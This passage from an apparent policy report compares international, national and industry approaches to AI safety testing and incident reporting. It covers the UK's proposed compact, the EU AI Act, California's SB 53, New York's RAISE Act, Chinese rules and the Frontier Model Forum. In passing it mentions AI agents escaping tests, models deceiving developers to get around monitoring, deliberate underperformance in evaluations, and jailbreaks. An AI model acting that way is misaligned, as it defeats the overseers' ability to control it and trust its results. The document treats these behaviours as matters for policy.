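The UK wants a larger group of countries to reach an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, set out the idea in September and offered Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four guardrails:

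- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, because developers are open about them and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

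Negotiators would have to turn these aims into rules. For the second guardrail, they would need to define an incident, choose who receives reports and set a deadline. For the third, they would need to decide how much access the experts get and what happens if a developer refuses.

Burnham also said he was opening the "capabilities and expertise" of UK AISI to other countries. This could be the most useful part of the plan for a government with no testers. AISI might train that government's officials, or test a released model in the local language. But the announcement did not cover which countries could ask, who would pay, or whether AISI would share what it learns from models that companies lend it in confidence. The last point matters most, because a developer might lend AISI less if it expected dozens of governments to see the results.

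The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. By early December, the closest text AISI had published was *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from 12 October. It sets out the practices that AISI considers most urgent, given that risks now emerge while a company is still developing a model. AISI hopes to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. The October text is therefore preparatory, and governments could not yet use it to judge whether a company complies.

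A White House official said that the United States, which hosts the Miami summit, would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). A compact that relies on existing institutes could satisfy that request, though the United States might still resist one that makes incident reports compulsory.

### Other channels between governments

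Governments can also draw on several arrangements that predate the Paris and Manchester plans. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, two days before the first AI safety summit (BFPG, 2023). The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025 and updated it in May 2026. Companies can volunteer to answer a common set of questions, such as how they assess risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

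The framework helps an official compare what companies say about their own practices, but it is much less useful for alerting the official to incidents. A company could give a full and honest account of its incident procedures without revealing that an agent had escaped from a test the previous week.

The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cybersecurity agencies jointly warned that frontier AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. They advised organisations to cut unnecessary access to their systems, install security fixes faster, deal with outdated software, tighten controls on who can log in, and rehearse their response to a breach. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) sets out the advice in full.

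The statement shows that a small group of countries with long experience of sharing secrets, including the United States, can agree on a public warning. However, the agencies addressed the potential victims of attacks and asked nothing of AI developers. They also warned about a general trend, and that kind of warning is easier to publish than one about a single company's model.

Agreements between pairs of institutes or governments fill some of the gaps. The table lists the UK's main ones, based on announcements by AISI and the British government.

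| Partner | Date | What the two sides agreed |
|---|---|---|
| France | February 2024 | Work together on AI safety through the research institute Inria |
| United States | April 2024 | Test models jointly; share research, access to models and staff |
| Canada | May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Work on compatible standards; share more information; explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |
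| Australia | May 2026 | Collaborate on best practice in evaluation; share research findings |
| Germany | June 2026 | Collaborate on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI |
| Norway | November 2026 | Share testing practices |

Two governments can tailor an agreement to how much they trust each other. Of the UK's agreements, only the one with the United States mentions shared access to models. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will send sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", which aren't open to Germany or Norway. But Germany could still sign an agreement with the UK, even though it never got a place in the Network.

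Pairwise agreements become harder to manage as the group grows. Ten countries would need 45 agreements to connect every pair, and a warning could reach some partners weeks after others. The Network or the Paris signatories could fix this with a single list of contacts and a common form for alerts, neither of which needs a treaty.

### Countries outside the circle

The Network has one African member and none from Latin America. Ghana, for instance, is not a member and has no access to Five Eyes channels. Its officials might get a test protocol from the Paris repository, but not the logs they would need after an accident.

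Defenders can reply that a warning often protects people whose governments never receive it. If AISI finds a flaw in a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can fix it there for users in every country at once. This doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Nor does it help a country decide whether to disconnect a hospital system in the days before a fix arrives. To help with that decision, the network would have to alert governments outside it, which would take fairly few resources. Bahrain and Sierra Leone have signed the Paris Declaration, so the group is not limited to countries with a well-known AI institute.

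### Access that others can withdraw

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Access resumed after 17 days.

This is a serious problem for the case for a network, which assumes that its members trust each other. The request came from AISI's closest partner, a founding member of the Network. A 17-day interruption could cover an entire testing period, since AISI once had less than a week to test a new model.

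The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew a similar lesson in November. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it praised AISI's work but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

Adding members does not solve this, because ten institutes without a right of access are in the same position as one. They can still test any model the public can use and download open-weight models, but they would find a dangerous ability only after attackers had the same opportunity. A right to earlier access has to come from national law, mainly in the countries where the developers are based.

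### Promises without deadlines

The Paris signatories set no date for the repository and no time limit for an alert, and did not define a serious incident. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. By contrast, a cybersecurity bill that the British government intends to pass would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Until the signatories define "timely" as precisely, nobody can check whether information meets that standard.

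Governments sometimes keep voluntary promises. In February 2026 AISI said that the Network would produce more detailed guidance later in the year, and it did so in July. But governments risk little by writing a guide to testing. A government that sends out an alert may embarrass one of its own companies or reveal a weakness in its own systems, so it will be tempted to wait. Deadlines therefore matter more for alerts than for guidance. The signatories could set a deadline for alerts without creating an institution, for example by promising to tell each other about a serious incident within three days of learning of it.

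### Disagreement in London

The UK coordinates the Network and is promoting the Compact, so its indecision affects both. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. MPs are pressing for stronger rules at home, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. A lawyer interviewed in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating this, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but is not forbidden to train.

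Burnham has sounded more urgent. He has warned that AI is approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. According to a Greek summary by Enikos, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Politico described his plan as a "coalition of the willing" and pointed to internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Burnham will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubts that the timeline will hold, given Burnham's first four months in office. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that he also needs the United States and China on board.

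There is a reasonable case for putting the international agreement first. Most developers of the strongest models are headquartered outside the UK, as the MPs acknowledged, so a British law would only partly cover them. But the MPs also listed independent verification and mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's framework. These are close to the Compact's second and third guardrails, and other governments may ask why they should accept duties that the UK has not yet put into law.

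## The case for national and regional regulation

UK AISI lost access to new models for 17 days in September 2026 because it had no legal right to them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal right to access general-purpose models, demand information from their developers and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Advocates of regulation start from the fact that a network or an industry body can only ask a developer for its records, while a state, or a union of states such as the EU, can compel the developer to hand them over.

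In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Sara Jacobs, a California congresswoman, was blunter in November 2026: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

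A government can also punish developers for concealing risks. Under SB 53, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it spoke in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The deterrent effect depends partly on the size of the penalty. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could therefore be fined up to $300 million in the EU, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

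Deterrence also depends on someone discovering violations. SB 53 therefore bars developers from retaliating against employees who tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

One argument for national regulation is that some tests require knowledge that governments will not share. An intelligence agency, for example, can judge whether a model is dangerously good at hacking by comparing the model's abilities with techniques the agency keeps secret. An international secretariat with staff from dozens of countries would struggle to get that material. But this secrecy also makes it harder for the agency to tell other governments what the test found.

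Accountability to voters is a more mixed advantage. Californians who think their legislators set the reporting threshold too high can vote them out, but they cannot vote out a company's board or an international agency's staff. However, people elsewhere who depend on a Californian model, such as a patient in Ghana, cannot vote for the legislators who regulate it.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A model is presumed to be in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the European Commission's enforcement powers began.

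The Act requires a provider to report a serious incident "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show compliance, sets deadlines in days. A company that signs the Code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. It has ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to trigger the duty. A company that hasn't signed must still report promptly, but it has no fixed deadline.

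The first report describes the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then has 60 days to submit a final version with a root cause analysis. The company should include any related pattern it has noticed, such as data on near misses, but a near miss alone does not trigger a report.

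The Act has a separate reporting channel for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days at most to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. The EU deferred the Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months in summer 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report, so for now the Act relies mostly on its rules for general-purpose models.

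Regulators need staff who can use their legal powers. When the safety chapter was published, the independent experts who led its drafting warned that the Commission needed many more technical staff. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They cited UK AISI as the example to follow, since it had hired researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without any regulation to enforce.

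### California and New York

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, which the legislators defined as a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
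- A catastrophic risk materialises. This means that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a loss of control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

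Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed, so it is the closest the law comes to requiring developers to report near misses. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. SB 53's penalties apply only to these large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would also have to report incidents but would face no fine under the law for failing to do so.

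New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

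The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Victims cannot sue under the Act, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). California likewise leaves enforcement of its reporting duty to the attorney general.

### China's rules

China regulates AI mainly through administrative rules. Under its measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could sway opinion. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, though the measures set no specific deadline.

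China's firmest reporting deadlines come from cybersecurity incident rules that took effect on 1 November 2025. The rules cover anyone who operates a network in China or provides services over one, which includes AI companies. For all but the lowest grade of incident, most operators have four hours to notify the provincial cyberspace office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to notify their sector's regulator and the police. These deadlines are far shorter than any in the West, but they apply only to incidents that damage networks, systems or data. The rules would probably not cover a model that deceived its developer without causing such damage.

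Rules from 2021 also restrict what information can leave China. The maker of a network product must report a security flaw to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may give details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If these rules extend to AI models, a researcher in Shanghai who found an attack that worked on several American models could warn each developer, but not UK AISI.

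| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | May the recipient pass the report abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes, where necessary, to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU |
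| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Not provided for; the law names the state legislature, governor, state agencies and federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Unclear; the office may inform "other governmental entities" |
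| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | Cybersecurity incident above the lowest grade | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Sector regulator and police; provincial cyberspace office | Not provided for |

### The American federal approach

The United States has no federal law requiring developers to test frontier models or report their failures. President Trump's main instrument is an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which concerns the hacking ability of AI models. Officials run a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

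Under the executive order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered model. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may itself come before the public one. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* cites press reports that a draft from late May would have set the period at 90 days. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the access beyond identifying covered models, and does not directly mention testing.

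The order also directed the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the companies and with operators of critical infrastructure. Its task is to find flaws in software, confirm them and get patches to the people who need them. The clearinghouse could help to fix a flaw that a model discovered in a hospital's database software, for example, but the order gives it no role in handling warnings about the models themselves, such as a report that one had escaped from a test.

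CAISI's testing agreements with five developers are separate from the order but also voluntary, so CAISI, like UK AISI, has no right to access a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's evaluations, which would spare developers a second round of tests for cyber risks. The order does not cover biological and chemical weapons, which CAISI also tests for.

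The federal approach has become less voluntary in practice since June. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which also describes a Senate proposal to license frontier models as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If that is right, companies already need something close to permission, although the June order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement. A later president could drop the practice as easily as this one adopted it, so even people who like the current policy have a reason to want a statute.

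### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in how much a company would have to do before release:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and Trahan has since revised it. The original bill would have made large developers undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
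- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

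The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on information sharing. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November proposing mandatory incident reporting, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress instead sets minimum standards, developers will have to follow those as well as any stricter rules in California and New York.

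### Duplicated tests and conflicting definitions

Critics of national regulation say that companies will have to repeat the same work for every government. A developer that sells a model in the United States and Europe might face the NSA's benchmark, a CAISI evaluation, a British test, the European requirements and, from the end of 2026, an outside audit. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so the company may be unable to use the results to satisfy EU officials.

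Legislators have partly addressed this problem. California and New York can both let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, although New York would still require a copy of each report. This option is of little use until a suitable federal rule exists. In Europe, signatories of the Code need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate and may be able to rely on international standards.

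Some repetition is also worthwhile. A second test, for example one with a larger computing budget, may find something that the first one missed. Requiring a company to describe the same incident on several forms is harder to justify.

American states have converged on definitions. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) repeats California's definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. The two laws also require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus that developers should adopt and publish such frameworks.

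That consensus doesn't extend to incidents. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory of the European Code has five days to report the breach. In California and New York, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The number of reports made under the Code therefore isn't comparable with the number made in California.

Europe also sets a lower threshold for coverage, a tenth of the American states'. The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its safety chapter. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the European threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. A regulator supervising hundreds of models would have less time for the most capable ones.

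### No duty to warn victims abroad

None of the regimes in the table requires anyone to warn a foreign government. If an American model failed and cut off power in Chile, the AI Office might learn of it within two days, because the European Code does not limit reports to harm inside the EU. But the Act would let the Office share confidential details with a Chilean regulator only if the two sides already had a confidentiality arrangement.

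California might receive a report within 15 days if the blackout caused deaths, injuries or enough damage. Its officials could pass the report to the federal government, which has no statutory duty to send it on. On a generous reading, the "appropriate" authority for the 24-hour notice could be one in Chile, but the legislators did not mention foreign bodies. Otherwise Chile might have to wait for the anonymised summary that California's emergency office will produce each year from 2027. New York's office has more freedom to share information because "other governmental entities" could include foreign ones. It may consider the need to coordinate with others, but it would not have to share anything.

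A legislature could fix this with a short amendment, for instance by requiring the office that receives a report to alert any country where people are in danger, leaving out trade secrets. The people who led the drafting of the Code wanted the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions on similar conditions. The obstacle is political, since foreign victims don't vote for the legislators who would have to act, and the developers are local employers. Liability like that proposed in the SAFE AI Act might give companies a reason to warn people abroad, but only if foreigners could sue under it, which only Congress can decide.

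### Countries with no developer to regulate

A country without a frontier developer can still regulate foreign companies if its law applies to everyone who sells there. The European Code is for providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The EU has had some success in getting access to AI models. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 June 2026 for access to its Mythos model, which had alarmed officials in Brussels and Washington since its launch in April. The agreement came two months before the Commission could have used its enforcement powers. The prospect of those powers may have helped, but Anthropic might have agreed without them.

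Controlling market access gives a government little power over a model that a company never sells in its territory. A developer could use a powerful model internally for months before offering it to European customers, if it ever does. California's rules on internal use fit this case better because they apply whether or not a developer releases the model, but the resulting summaries stay with Californian officials.

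A government with a small market also has less bargaining power. If Ghana demanded pre-release access to every model sold there, a developer could stop selling in Ghana and lose little revenue. A more modest law might work better, such as one requiring companies to send Ghana a copy of any report they file elsewhere about a model in use there. Complying would take almost no extra work, though a company might first need to remove details that another government wants kept secret.

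Small countries can also regulate together. Latvia has no frontier developer, but as an EU member it benefits from the Commission's powers over companies that want to sell to the whole European market. West African states could try to do the same through their own regional bloc. They would need a common law and staff able to enforce it. The EU took more than five years to go from the first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, to enforceable rules for general-purpose models.

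## The case for industry-led sharing and testing

Rules can take years to write, but a developer that finds a flaw in its own model can often act the same day. Suppose an engineer notices that an oddly worded prompt gets a model to explain how to shut down a water plant. The engineer can search the logs for accounts that used the prompt, block them and add a filter within hours. A regulator would first have to hear about the flaw, then request the logs and find someone able to interpret them. Supporters of industry-led sharing would leave most of the work to the companies because they already have the evidence and can fix the model themselves. Companies also employ many of the people with the skills to do this work, and UK AISI has recruited from them.

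Testing methods also change faster than legislatures can amend a statute. If a law had fixed a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, testers following it would now badly underestimate what the strongest models can do. An industry body can revise its advice whenever its members agree. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, issued papers in June and July 2026 on securing AI agents and on testing models in several languages, according to its *Publications* page. The speed of change is a good argument against detailed statutes, but a weaker one against a law like the EU's, which leaves much of the detail to a code of practice.

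In June 2026 the Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective" than starting new institutions. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), he also argued that the hacking abilities of new models should not have been a surprise. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%.

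But Meserole conceded that policymakers knew little about this trend. That weakens his case for existing channels, because the companies had founded the Forum three years earlier partly to keep governments informed.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

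- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

None of the categories covers incidents themselves. If an agent escaped from a test, a member could report the flaw that let it out or the ability it displayed, but the agreement does not provide for an account of the escape itself.

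The Forum has not published a step-by-step procedure, but its documents suggest how companies might share a report. Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on Google's models. Anthropic's staff would check that the jailbreak fits one of the three categories and send it through the Forum's confidential system. Google's safety team could then try the prompt on its own models and train them to refuse it.

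The Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including threat detection, model evaluations and safety research. All nine are limited to safety and security, so Google, for example, could not use a report from Anthropic to make a more competitive product. The published terms set no deadline for sending a report and do not require recipients to fix reported flaws.

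Governments do not automatically receive the information that companies share through the Forum. The companies initially restricted sharing to Forum members, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with "government partners". A company can warn a government directly, and many developers have a voluntary channel to CAISI. But an official in Ghana or Norway would learn of the jailbreak only if a company or another government chose to tell them.

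Competition law limits what members can tell each other, because it restricts how far rivals may coordinate on prices or output. If OpenAI warned Google that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen, it would also reveal how advanced the model was and perhaps when it would go on sale. An agreement to delay both companies' models would be even riskier legally, because the companies would be jointly restricting what they sell.

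The Forum says that its legal arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Even so, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency. Companies that fear lawsuits or bad publicity will share less, so a channel like this probably needs some confidentiality to exist.

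### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had "successfully shared" the information the agreement covers, from security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could help either a legitimate scientist or an attacker.

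In the May issue brief, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said shared information had led to concrete improvements across member firms. It gave no example of a flaw that a member fixed because of another member's warning.

Neither document contains the numbers an outsider would need to judge the scheme. The Forum has not said how many reports members sent, how long the reports took to arrive or how many led to a fix. As of September 2026, its list of publications showed no later update, so there is no public account of whether members used the channel after the Hugging Face breach in July. The available evidence shows only that the channel exists and that its owners say they use it.

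According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum had $3 million in operating revenue for all its work in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. It also supports the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund financed by the Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund awarded about $9 million to 23 recipients in its first two rounds.

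### The Seoul commitments and company frameworks

A larger group of companies had already made promises about testing at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments published. Four more had joined by early 2025. The signatories are more international than the Forum's six American members and include Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Mistral AI from France.

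The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

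The commitments cover information sharing in less detail. Companies agreed to "work toward" it and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, information too sensitive to publish. They also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in their risk assessments, so a company could comply by saying that no outsider did.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. A typical framework lists severe risks, sets a capability threshold for each and ties safeguards to it. For example, a threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model has reached that threshold, the company must add stronger filters and protect the model's weights better before release.

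A framework forces a company to decide on a course of action before it has a profitable product ready to release. But the company sets the threshold, usually interprets the test results and can revise the document later. The text of a framework also doesn't show whether the company has kept its commitments.

### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators can check some of a company's judgements. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how much a model can do without human help, and Apollo Research looks for deception. The developer usually gives them early access to the model under a confidentiality agreement, and they send their findings to the developer before publishing any.

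METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 shows what an evaluator may gain and give up under such an arrangement. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, which made it easier to check whether the model had deliberately underperformed in the tests. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this condition and said it did not apply to its other published reports.

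Other groups build tests that anyone responsible for safety can reuse. With money from the AI Safety Fund, the non-profit SecureBio developed a 322-question test on solving practical problems in virus research. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. If two of them ran it on the same model under the same conditions, they could compare their scores.

### A standards body without a regulator

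The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord calls for each company to set up internal controls, put a dedicated team in charge of them, hire an outside auditor and form an independent board committee to oversee the work. Several of these practices were already in place at the six companies (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

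Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to create a permanent body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

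The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards, according to 金融界's Chinese account, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). That could make promises like those from Seoul much easier to check, since each company currently chooses its own thresholds. The founders have not decided whether the authority would run tests itself.

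The companies modeled their planned AI authority on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. But it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. The AI authority would have no government supervisor, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that its enforcement powers are not settled. A developer that disliked its findings might leave.

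The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. A second Chinese account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went further.

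### What companies ask of governments

Some leading companies now say that self-governance is not enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put proposals to the UN Security Council in September (summarised by Xinhua). OpenAI published a policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, on 21 October, and Microsoft followed in December with *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). The table lists their requests.

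| Proposal | Testing | Incidents and warnings | Cooperation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman at the UN | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents | Secure channels linking governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts |
| Amodei at the UN | Common global tests for misuse and loss of control | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Ways for states to assess models and verify commitments; narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
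| OpenAI's blueprint | Stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release; support for independent assessments | Better monitoring and incident response, drawing on lessons from incidents involving agents | International collaboration so that safety keeps pace with capabilities |
| Microsoft's paper | Mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release | Mandatory reports of defined critical incidents; protected sharing of near misses | Joint testing exercises, national contact points and recognition of equivalent assessments |

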